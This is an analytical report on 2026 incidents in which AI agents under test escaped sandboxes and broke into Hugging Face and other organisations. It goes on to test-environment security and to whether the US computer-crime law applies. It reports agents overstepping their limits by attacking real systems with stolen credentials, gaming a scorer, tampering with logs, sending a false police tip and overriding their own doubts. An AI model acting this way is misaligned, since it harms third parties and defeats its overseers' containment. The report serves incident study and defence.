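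OpenAI then discovered the administrator-level break-in, rebuilt the service and closed the route the agents had used. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the outage didn't know how significant the message board was, although its responders had identified the board eight days before. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

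### The break-in, from 8 to 13 July

Agents were back on the internet within about a day, and by that evening they had a new message board. OpenAI later brought in three outside researchers to study what the agents did next. The researchers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Their 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most around 6% used the board.

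An internal research model did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work well with other agents, and never meant to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers with safeguards on, also took part.

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took over roughly four and a half days. The agents spent about two and a half of those days inside its systems, according to the company's timeline as quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The daily counts below come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, and the stages come mostly from OpenAI's report.

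| Date | Actions | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Agents got out of the sandbox and took over an application that a customer was running at the cloud company Modal |
| 10 July | 1,135 | They looked for a way into Hugging Face and found 14 exposed access keys belonging to its users |
| 11 July | 7,677 | They obtained secrets from Hugging Face's servers, then ran their own commands there |
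| 12 July | 3,892 | They gained administrator-level control of several groups of servers and copied private data |
| 13 July | 1,130 | They got into private source code and changed some of it, but none of the changes went live |

On 11 July, the agents averaged more than five actions a minute over the full day. They went from running commands on one server to administrator-level control in under 13 hours.

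In all, agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and got credentials for the company's cloud accounts and internal messaging. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models and datasets on its platform. The agents also used exposed credentials for four accounts on other services, and in two of those they only read data, according to OpenAI (2026).

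### What the agents were after

OpenAI first explained the attack as an attempt to steal the test answers. Wijk and colleagues think the main aim was to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a general way to produce flags, so they hardly needed to steal any. But some had read in the ExploitGym paper that a flag counts only if the agent got it through the assigned flaw. These agents looked for a way to make their cheating pass as a proper solution, and hoped Hugging Face held records of other test runs that would help.

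OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent got its flag. The agents broke into another company, but this didn't improve their scores.

Much of this seems to have happened because some tasks were impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that they were going too far. "This is arguably unauthorized," one wrote, before noting that it still had a goal to reach. Another reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused, but it carried on when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorisation. A few agents refused to take part and called the attack unethical. But of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% quickly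 joined in. This figure excludes the many agents that never found the board.

### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, when the AI system it uses to sort through security alerts flagged it. The company then tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own machines.

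Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July. The company had informed law enforcement, but it didn't know who was behind the attack or which model the agents ran on. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected its data.

Meanwhile, agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network. On 19 July they gained administrator control of a group of research machines, and a security alert finally led OpenAI to investigate. On 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own incident response. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face did.

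OpenAI says it took those five days because it didn't know its own agents were responsible, and that it announced the connection within about a day of finding it. It was quick to disclose the connection but slow to detect it, since the agents had been taking secrets from Hugging Face's servers nine days before OpenAI realised.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That's plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made this estimate after the incident, and monitors usually do better on cases their designers have already studied than on new ones.

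The outside researchers worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, without payment, and received more than a thousand transcripts. OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say that, apart from the removals they mention, it took out nothing important to their conclusions. Their findings therefore provide some independent evidence about the agents' motives, but OpenAI's explanation of why nobody stopped the test on 27 June rests only on its own report.

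### Anthropic's test incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the live systems of three organisations during hacking tests. The tests ran in an environment built by Irregular, a security-testing company, and without the cyber safeguards that come with Anthropic's released models.

The instructions were quite different from those in the OpenAI case. The testers told Claude to break into another machine on the network and find a flag, as part of a fictional scenario. They also told it that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment and left it connected to the open internet. Claude attacked real systems while following the instructions for the exercise, and it didn't have to defeat a barrier to reach them.

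The three incidents involved six test runs, four of which hit the same organisation, and the earliest was in April (Willison, 2026). Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, so about one in 23,500 ended in a break-in. This rate doesn't measure how likely Claude is to attack a real target when it encounters one, because in most runs it may never have encountered one.

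Anthropic most wanted to see a model recognise a real target and stop without being prompted. It saw this in only one of the three, according to a passage quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, and it cautioned against drawing conclusions from so few cases.

The review also missed a fourth break-in. Anthropic found it in August, when it discovered more runs with internet access while collecting transcripts for METR. The break-in happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed it about eight months later, on 9 September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

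Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, roughly 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is fairly reassuring, although Claude may miss the same problems as the Claude models whose transcripts it reviews. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* describes a monitor that accepted the misbehaving model's reasoning.

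The same article argues that the September assessment contradicts the explanation Anthropic gave in July. TechSpot quotes Anthropic as now admitting both a "failure of operational security" and that its models are not "perfectly aligned". METR is investigating independently, with wider access than the researchers had at OpenAI. Its agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets Anthropic employees share confidential information.

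### Smaller intrusions and slow reports

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes milder behaviour. In some cases Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. In others it submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token, or used link-shortening services to get past limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

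Anthropic judged that the effects were minimal. It didn't name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing their weaknesses, so outsiders can't easily check that judgement.

IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to recall seeing someone who matched a description. It left the name and contact fields blank. The false tip could have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person, though sending it wasn't a break-in.

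OpenAI's review also found smaller cases in which its models had used exposed credentials during other tests to get into a few accounts, in addition to the four in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said in July that it was notifying the services' owners and had seen no evidence of wider effects on the services.

The Hugging Face disclosure was faster than that of Anthropic's January incident, which took eight months to come out. In the Hugging Face case, the victim had already gone public and called in the police.

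METR has now listed 44 incidents involving the big developers' agents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The list includes agents that went against what their users wanted, escaped from a test or presented made-up results as real. Many of these incidents are far less serious than a break-in, and the count depends heavily on what companies look for and choose to report.

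### The British test

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own hacking tests. The model's cyber safeguards were off, as in the other tests. This time, the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains.

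The model could therefore reach outside systems without a wrong setting or a sandbox flaw. Once it was online, only its own restraint and the people watching it could keep it within bounds. In September, Anthropic was still planning to assess the transcripts itself.

### Sorting the failures

Four things can go wrong in these tests. *Configuration* fails when people set up the environment differently from what they intended. *Containment* fails when the agent gets through an existing barrier. *Model behaviour* fails when the agent does something its task didn't call for and that it had reason to think was off limits. *Supervision* fails when people or monitors don't detect a problem in time, or detect it and don't act.

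These causes are hard to separate in practice. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the software and standing instructions that its customers get. So the behaviour depended on the model and also on a human decision about how to run it. Nor would such a reduction have been certain to prevent the break-in. A hundredth of 700 agents is still seven, and a single agent found the first way into Hugging Face's servers. (This is only a rough guide, since the agents influenced each other.)

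The break-ins in Anthropic's four test incidents could not have happened without the configuration error. We can't infer from this what Claude would have done if the testers had described its situation correctly. Anthropic could test that by replaying the incidents without the false statement.

| What failed | Clear cases | Uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Anthropic's four test incidents, where an environment described as offline was online | Hugging Face: OpenAI gave the software service internet access on purpose, but overlooked where that could lead |
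| Containment | Hugging Face, where agents used previously unknown flaws to get out | Anthropic's October cases, where Claude got around restrictions that may not have been meant as security barriers |
| Model behaviour | Hugging Face and the British test | Anthropic's four test incidents, because the testers had told Claude to attack and that nothing was real |
| Supervision | Hugging Face, where staff let the test continue after an alert; Anthropic's January incident, which went unnoticed for months | The message board that an OpenAI team saw in late May, because OpenAI was still reviewing why this didn't lead to an earlier response |

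## How can test environments and deployment pipelines be secured?

Companies had official advice on most of these failures before 2026. In November 2023, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the US agency CISA and agencies from 16 other countries jointly published guidelines for developing AI systems securely. NIST added a supplement on generative AI to its guidance on secure software development in July 2024. In May 2025, CISA, the NSA, the FBI and several allied agencies published advice on protecting the data that AI systems learn from. Nearly all of this advice applies conventional security to each stage between the training data and the customer.

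| Stage | What could go wrong | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and tasks | Someone plants harmful data, or a broken task rewards cheating | Trusted sources, checks for later changes, review of tasks |
| Outside software | A package contains malicious code | Fixed, verified versions |
| Research machines | One compromised program leads to many others | Separate accounts with narrow, short-lived credentials |
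| Testing | An agent reaches real systems | Isolation and live monitoring |
| Release | Someone swaps the model or app for an altered copy | Signatures and a second person's approval |
| Service to customers | An intruder takes over accounts or servers | Separation from research, logs and alarms |

### Checking what goes in and what comes out

Many of these checks rely on a *hash*, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash. If a lab records a dataset's hash when it collects the data, it can confirm before training that nobody has altered the data since. The data may still have been bad from the start, so the lab also has to record where each part came from and decide which sources to trust.

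Models also learn from practice tasks, and a badly built task can teach them bad behavior even without an attacker. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. The agent found a flaw that let it copy the hidden library, submitted the copy and received a reward. OpenAI discovered this after the Hugging Face break-in. Axios reports that OpenAI's training also rewarded some agents that had probed their surroundings when their tools didn't work. Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them, so in April 2026 it froze changes to them for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from broken tasks to rewards for cheating.

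In a later experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model then tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations. It had misbehaved less before this training. Eighty bad environments would probably do less harm in a normal training run, where good ones would greatly outnumber them. Still, the experiment is a good reason to treat reviewing training tasks as a security measure.

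Outside software is hard to check because companies use so much of it. In May 2026, a compromise of TanStack, web-development tools that programmers download from a public registry, reached OpenAI. OpenAI said the attackers could access a "limited subset of source code". Tech Jacks Solutions pointed out that OpenAI hadn't specified how much that was, and advised companies to update the ChatGPT app on their Macs. Six months earlier, an attacker had stolen data from Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used on its website for developers. OpenAI warned customers that the data included names and email addresses, and stopped using Mixpanel.

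The usual defence against a tampered package is to *pin* it. The lab specifies the hash of the exact version it has checked, and its machines reject anything else. Pinning also blocks automatic security updates, so someone has to review new versions quickly. It doesn't prevent a supplier like Mixpanel from losing data held on its own servers. The best protection against that is to give suppliers less data.

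An AI agent can also plant a malicious package itself. In one of Anthropic's test incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published one on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, believing this was part of a simulation. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). One was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. Claude's code stole credentials from the scanner, and Claude used them to get further into the company's systems. A machine meant to run unknown code shouldn't hold credentials that an attacker could use.

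A lab should be able to show that the model it releases is the one it tested. The NCSC and CISA recommend computing hashes or signatures for model files as soon as training ends. A *signature* combines the file's hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the file hasn't changed and that the key's owner approved it. Servers can refuse to load a model without a valid signature. But a model trained on poisoned data will get a valid signature too.

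In OpenAI's July incident, an agent attempted a similar swap with test software instead of a model. It replaced a trusted package in the internal store with its own version to get another machine to run it. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did. Any machine that requested the package by hash rather than by name should have rejected the substitute.

Signatures are also secure only if the signing key stays secret. Artifactory, the internal software service at the centre of the incident, used a signing key to issue access passes. Agents obtained the key and made themselves administrator passes. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found key material that the earlier agents had left behind, and did the same. Labs can make this much harder by keeping keys in hardware that signs on request but never reveals them.

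### Limiting what a stolen credential can do

Every person and program should have a separate account that can do only what its job requires, a principle known as *least privilege*. At OpenAI, many research programs shared one Artifactory credential. That credential let agents write to the service, so they didn't need a software flaw to build their first message board. Shared credentials also make it harder for an investigator to tell from the logs which program did what.

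The Hugging Face breach shows how much account permissions and network restrictions matter. One stolen credential gave the agents administrator control of two groups of servers almost immediately, because its account had such broad permissions. But the agents never got into the main database, which accepted connections only over private links and from approved addresses, according to SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach*.

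Credentials should also expire quickly. This helps most against old leaks, such as the 14 Hugging Face keys that agents found in a public dataset, and less against a fast thief. On 11 July, agents posted Hugging Face's production credentials to their message board 26 minutes after they first extracted data from its servers, so a credential that lasted an hour could still have worked.

Security teams need alarms for unusual account behavior as well as invalid credentials. For example, an account that normally downloads software packages has no reason to create administrator accounts. The logs should go to a machine that the monitored program can't alter, particularly since OpenAI's models sometimes tried to tamper with their own message logs. OpenAI is also adding tripwires. A typical one is a fake password left where an intruder would find it. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so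 any attempt is very likely to be a real problem.

### Why “no internet access” often leaves a way out

*Physical isolation* means that no cable or wireless link connects the test machines to anything else. *Logical isolation* means that the machines share a network or hardware with others, but software rules keep them apart. Logical isolation is cheaper and easier to change, but it fails if the software has a flaw or someone misconfigures it.

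Sandboxes also vary in strength. Many are *containers*, which share the core of the host computer's operating system. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents used a recently published flaw in that core to escape a container and take over the machine it ran on. A *virtual machine* has its own operating system, so an intruder has to break through another layer to reach the host. Virtual machines can have flaws too, but OpenAI now requires them for high-risk tests.

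Cutting a sandbox's direct internet connection isn't enough if the sandbox can still reach a service that is online, as OpenAI's could with Artifactory. When OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory in July, it fixed particular flaws but left the connection in place, and agents were soon back online. OpenAI later removed Artifactory from that research environment.

A sandbox can be connected to the outside through a channel that few people think of as internet access. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes a weakness in the sandbox where ChatGPT runs code. The sandbox blocked ordinary web traffic but allowed look-ups in DNS, the internet's address book. The security firm Check Point showed that these look-ups could carry data out and commands in. OpenAI fixed the weakness in February 2026, and there was no evidence that anyone had abused it.

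Jason Keirstead, technology chief of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that it was "entirely unnecessary" for OpenAI's sandboxed agents to have access to a caching proxy, a service that fetches and stores outside files. He is probably right for many tests, because the testers can install all the software beforehand and then disconnect the machine. OpenAI says that some research programs needed to browse or install packages while running. That justifies a connection for those programs, but it is a weak reason to give one to a hacking test with the safeguards off.

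The sandbox's connection to the model controlling the agent is harder to remove, because the model usually runs on other machines. Anthropic now asks outside testers to allow only this connection by default and to keep the credentials for it outside the sandbox. A fully isolated test would need the model's machines inside the isolated area too, which is expensive and requires putting a copy of the weights there.

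Anthropic concedes that it relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Several layers are much better, but an agent could still break out when a lab runs thousands of them. If an agent had to get through three independent barriers and had a 10% chance at each, it would succeed one time in a thousand. If 1,200 agents tried, roughly as many as used OpenAI's July message board, the chance that at least one got out would be about 70%. The chance would be higher if the agents shared discoveries. The lab can greatly reduce it by stopping the test after the first few attempts, so isolation has to include monitoring that detects them.

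Daniel Alabi, an assistant professor at the University of Illinois, also thinks OpenAI relied too much on its initial judgement. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that he wants testers to reassess the risk whenever a long-running agent gains a new ability. OpenAI had a clear chance to do this on 27 June, when staff traced a security alert to its agents and let the test continue. The Stack also cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had received a warning about its training approach after models escaped their environments in earlier tests.

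The precautions needed in Anthropic's case were simpler. Anthropic acknowledges that it and its partner should have checked every route to the internet before starting and watched the tests live. The same outside partner had built the environments in all four incidents, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, so a careful check of that partner's setup might have prevented them all.

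### What the labs changed

Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on 23 July, the day its review turned up runs with possible internet access. It later resumed them under new rules, which it also asked outside organisations to follow if they test unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Anthropic wants testers to do the following:

- Confirm that the sandbox is offline before every evaluation.
- Let the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.
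- Check that each task has a solution, since agents often look for other routes when it doesn't.
- State which targets and actions are allowed.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end the run if it goes out of bounds.

Testers should also write “You should not access the internet” instead of “You do not have internet access”. If someone has misconfigured the sandbox, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false and gives the model a reason to think that real systems are simulated.

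Anthropic's new monitor blocks an apparent escape attempt before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI aims for its new monitor to notify staff within 30 minutes, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. On that schedule, the 11 July agents would have had time to share Hugging Face's credentials before anyone stopped them, unless an earlier step had set off the alarm. Automatic blocking is faster, but it will interrupt some harmless tests, and it only works on behaviour that the monitor recognises.

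OpenAI's rule about pausing may be its most useful change. On 27 June its staff knew the alarm was real, and the rule would have required them to stop the test. But OpenAI wrote the rule for monitors that read a model's reasoning, while the June alert came from a network security tool. It would make sense to apply the rule to both kinds of alert.

OpenAI also stopped training and running the research model behind most of the attack on 25 July, and locked away its weights. OpenAI says that high-risk tests now run behind two separate layers of network controls and can't reach the internet even indirectly, except for a store of saved web pages that some tests need. When OpenAI published its list of changes, some were still plans, and it was still “developing” the tool for shutting down every test of a given type. OpenAI expects the tighter security to slow its research, according to *OpenAI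 Models Hack Hugging Face*.

Anthropic started a broader security effort in April, before any of these incidents became public. It moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, as Fortune (2026) also reports. The company blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to weights or customer data. Anthropic says the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. A company can work hard to secure the systems it considers valuable and overlook a test environment that contains no secrets, but that environment still needs protection if the agent inside it can attack other people.

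In October, Anthropic cut live web access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had misused real websites, Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The suspension is to last until Anthropic is confident that it can control its agents, according to Сизов (2026) in the Ukrainian report *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*. Anthropic also said its alignment training was not yet sufficient for skills such as searching the web and using a computer.

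Suspending live internet access during evaluations is a sensible stopgap, because an agent can't misuse a website it can't reach, whereas monitors and instructions sometimes fail. But the suspension doesn't cover internal use, where some of the October cases occurred. Customers' agents will work on the live internet, so if Anthropic tests only on saved or imitation websites, it may miss behaviour that appears when a real site blocks the agent or requires payment. When it restores access, it could limit each test to sites whose owners have agreed to take part.

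### The victim's side

The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed Claude's break-ins, which began in April. Hugging Face did much better, with an AI system that connected separate warning signs. Even so, the agents went from extracting secrets to running commands on its servers in about eleven and a half hours, on a Saturday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day.

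A victim's immediate job is to remove the intruder and replace every credential the intruder might have seen. Rebuilding compromised machines is safer than cleaning them, because an attacker can leave hidden ways back in. Within hours of discovering what had happened on its own network, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created. It also began to rebuild the affected systems.

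The victim then has to tell several groups. Customers need to know whether to replace their keys, and software suppliers need to know about flaws that could expose others. Police need to know because they may be able to identify an unknown attacker. If personal data is involved, EU law generally gives a company 72 hours from discovering the breach to tell the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. After OpenAI came forward, it wasn't clear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

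A lab that discovers its own agent was the intruder should tell the victim straight away, since the victim may not know. Anthropic identified its first three incidents by Friday 24 July and started notifying the organisations the following Monday. A weekend is a long time to leave an organisation exposed when its credentials have been stolen. In October, Anthropic notified each affected government agency and briefed the White House, according to IANS.

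These notices should state precisely what investigators checked. Hugging Face found no unauthorised package that had gone out to users, but Dubach observes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that this doesn't mean the agents lacked the access to publish one. Similarly, finding no bulk copying in the available logs doesn't prove that nothing left the network.

AI can help with the work of investigating a fast, automated attack. After AI agents running with their safeguards switched off attacked Hugging Face, the company had its own AI agents go through more than 17,000 recorded events and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. It used an open-weight model because commercial models' safeguards had blocked the attack commands and malicious code it needed to submit.

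Hugging Face doesn't think providers should drop their safeguards. Providers could instead verify security teams in advance and give them fewer restrictions, since a company that has just discovered an intruder can't wait for approval. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme of this kind, but only after the attack.

Hugging Face therefore advises companies to set up a capable model on their own machines before they need it. This also keeps the attacker's data and any stolen credentials in the logs from going to an outside provider. The SANS Internet Storm Center adds that companies should test their tools on real attack material beforehand. Many small organisations can't afford the hardware for a large model or the staff to maintain it. They would probably be better off hiring a security firm that already has both, as long as they sign the contract before an attack.

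## Is an autonomous AI break-in a crime under existing law?

A person who did to Hugging Face what OpenAI's agents did would almost certainly face criminal charges. Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm made this point at a US Senate hearing in autumn 2026 by suggesting replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on the incident. According to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), he said the result would read like an indictment that included the defendant's own confession. Ohm is probably right, but his substitution adds a person who meant to break in, which a prosecutor lacks in the actual case.

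### What a prosecutor has to prove

The main federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), whose text is in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. The simplest of its several offences that might apply punishes "whoever ... intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access, and thereby obtains" information from a protected computer. A prosecutor has to prove four things.

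The defendant has to be someone the word "whoever" covers. Companies count as well as people, so OpenAI could be a defendant.

The defendant has to have accessed the computer intentionally. Entering it by accident isn't enough.

The access must be unauthorised or go beyond what the defendant was allowed to reach. An outsider who uses stolen credentials has no authorisation, even if the system accepts the login.

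Finally, the offence requires a result, but obtaining any information from a "protected computer" is enough. That term covers practically any computer connected to the internet, including one abroad if its use affects American commerce or communication. A first offence carries up to a year in prison, or up to five if, for example, the information is worth more than $5,000 or the offender wanted a commercial advantage.

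Federal prosecutors also follow a Department of Justice charging policy titled *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, last updated in May 2022. They don't bring a case of access without authorisation unless the defendant, at the time, "knew of the facts that made the defendant's access without authorization". Prosecutors can prove this knowledge with a technical barrier (even one that failed), a clear warning, or the defendant's own words. The policy is only guidance, which the department could change, but the statute would still contain the word "intentionally".

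The table applies the four elements to three break-ins that look the same to the victim.

| Element | An employee breaks in | A criminal directs an agent to break in | A lab's test agent breaks in unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Whoever" | The employee | The criminal | The lab and its staff, but not the agent |
| Intentional access | Yes | Yes, with the agent as a tool | No human meant to enter the victim's computers |
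| Without authorisation | Yes, and the employee knows it | Yes, and the criminal knows it | Yes, but the staff don't know there is a victim |
| Result | Copied data | Copied data | Copied data |
| Crime? | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

The test agent's break-in doesn't meet the requirement of intentional access, and it wouldn't meet the Justice Department's requirement of knowledge either. The law normally derives a company's intentions from those of the people who work for it. If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to improve a test result, a court could have treated the employee's intention as the company's. But an agent isn't an employee, and no employee intended the break-in.

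Above the Law's *OpenAI's New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* argues that the agents' own purpose can supply the missing intent, because the models were trying to get into Hugging Face and purpose is what matters under the statute. The agents' written reasoning is consistent with this, since one of them called its own plan arguably unauthorised. But the statute requires the defendant to have the intent, and here the intent is the agent's while the defendant would be OpenAI or its staff. The article concludes that OpenAI and its staff have a very good case that they aren't criminally responsible, and compares the test to taking the brakes off a car for a crash test.

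Anthropic's test incidents are harder to judge, because the testers did tell Claude to break into a machine, though they believed the machine was part of the exercise. Someone who misreads a unit number and has a locksmith open a stranger's storage unit, thinking it is their own, isn't a burglar. That person would be in a much worse legal position if they noticed the mistake and let the locksmith carry on, and so would a lab that saw its agent inside a stranger's network and didn't stop the test.

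### Would recklessness be enough?

Another part of the CFAA, section 1030(a)(5), deals with damage. It has three versions:

- (A) requires someone to send a program or command knowingly and to cause damage intentionally.
- (B) applies to whoever "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and as a result "recklessly causes damage".
- (C) requires the same intentional access, followed by damage and loss. The defendant doesn't have to have been reckless about the damage.

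Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), lawyers at Ballard Spahr, think version (B) could apply to AI labs. They argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that a company consciously takes a serious risk if it tells a very capable model to exploit software flaws, switches off the safeguards and leaves some route to the internet. The facts support them on recklessness. OpenAI's staff had helped write a paper showing that agents on this test often took routes nobody had assigned, and on 27 June other staff let the test continue after tracing a security alert to the agents.

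In *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* (2026), Laurie Voss, a software developer who stresses that none of this is legal advice, points out that even the versions of the crime that cover reckless or accidental damage require the access itself to be intentional.

Voss has the better reading of the text. In version (B), "intentionally" modifies "accesses" and "recklessly" modifies "causes damage". OpenAI may have been reckless about whether its agents would get out, but no version of the offence covers recklessness about access. OpenAI did start the test intentionally, but running a program on its own machines isn't unauthorised access to anyone else's.

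A prosecutor would also have to prove damage, which the CFAA defines as an impairment to the "integrity or availability" of data, programs or systems. Copying a file leaves the original intact and available, but the agents changed some of Hugging Face's private source code, and the company had to rebuild the machines they had taken over. A prosecutor could cite both as evidence of damage. The cost of the clean-up counts as "loss", a separate term in the statute.

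#### The Morris worm

Cohen and colleagues rely partly on the best-known case about a program that escaped its author's control. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a *worm*, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He wanted to show how weak network security was, and he tried to keep the worm from slowing anything down. It checked whether each computer already had a copy and, if so, moved on. Morris worried that programmers would protect their machines by making them falsely report a copy, so he made the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often it would check the same computer. Computers crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centres, and each site spent between $200 and more than $53,000 dealing with the worm. Morris and a friend sent out instructions for killing it, but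 the clogged network delayed them until it was too late.

A jury convicted Morris, and he got three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine. He appealed, arguing that he had never intended any damage. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit decided that this didn't matter, because the word "intentionally" in the statute applied only to the access.

This supports Cohen and colleagues' argument in two ways. A defendant can be guilty without intending the damage, and without choosing the victims, since the worm found those by itself. But Morris had designed the worm to get into other people's computers, using two software flaws, the trust between connected machines, and guessed passwords. OpenAI was not in his position, because it had put its agents in a sandbox to keep them out of such computers. A lab that released an agent with instructions to break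 into whatever it could find would be in Morris's position.

The court's account of the law's history further weakens the recklessness theory. When Congress revised the law in 1986, it wanted to exclude what a Senate report called "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. Congress has since rewritten the part of the law under which the jury convicted Morris, but versions (B) and (C) still require intentional access.

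Cohen and colleagues also cite *Bowen v. Porsche*, a 2021 case about a remote software update that accidentally damaged a car's system. The judge let the claim go ahead, but Porsche had meant to send the update to the car, so the case has the same limitation as Morris's.

They advise companies to write down the risks before reducing safeguards, and to record who approved the decision. This is sensible, and could help a company show that it took care. It could also hurt the company in court, because a memo that lists "the agent might escape and attack someone" proves that the company knew about the risk.

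#### Do repeated incidents supply the knowledge?

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company to have such an incident could say it didn't know this could happen. Kajunju thinks that after a second, third or fourth incident, a company at least knows it can. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) makes the milder claim that the next company will find it harder to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the consequences.

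In law, knowledge requires practical certainty, so being aware that something can happen is at most recklessness. But with enough test runs, a possibility can become a near certainty. Six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic first reviewed ended in a break-in. If a lab ran the same number again in the same way, the chance of at least one more break-in would be about 99.8%. This figure treats the runs as independent, although four of the six break-ins hit the same organisation. Under Kajunju's argument, a lab that did this without fixing anything would be in serious trouble, but a lab that first checked that its sandboxes were offline would not, because the old rate would no longer apply.

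Even if a lab knew its AI system would break in, that might not satisfy the statute. In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the offence of obtaining information because it thought knowledge was too low a standard. A prosecutor could reply that courts sometimes treat a person who is practically certain of a result as intending it. That argument is reasonable, but nobody has tested it in a case against an AI lab.

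Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" under the law's current wording. He also doubted that amending the law would help, because such laws are meant to be neutral about technology. His view deserves weight because he helped develop the department's policies on when to use this law.

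### Amazon v. Perplexity

On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit became the first US appeals court to decide how the CFAA applies to AI agents. The court's jurisdiction includes California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

The case concerned Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can do things like find and buy products. Amazon told Perplexity before the launch that it didn't want such agents in its shop. Perplexity launched anyway, and chose not to send the label that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon while the case went on.

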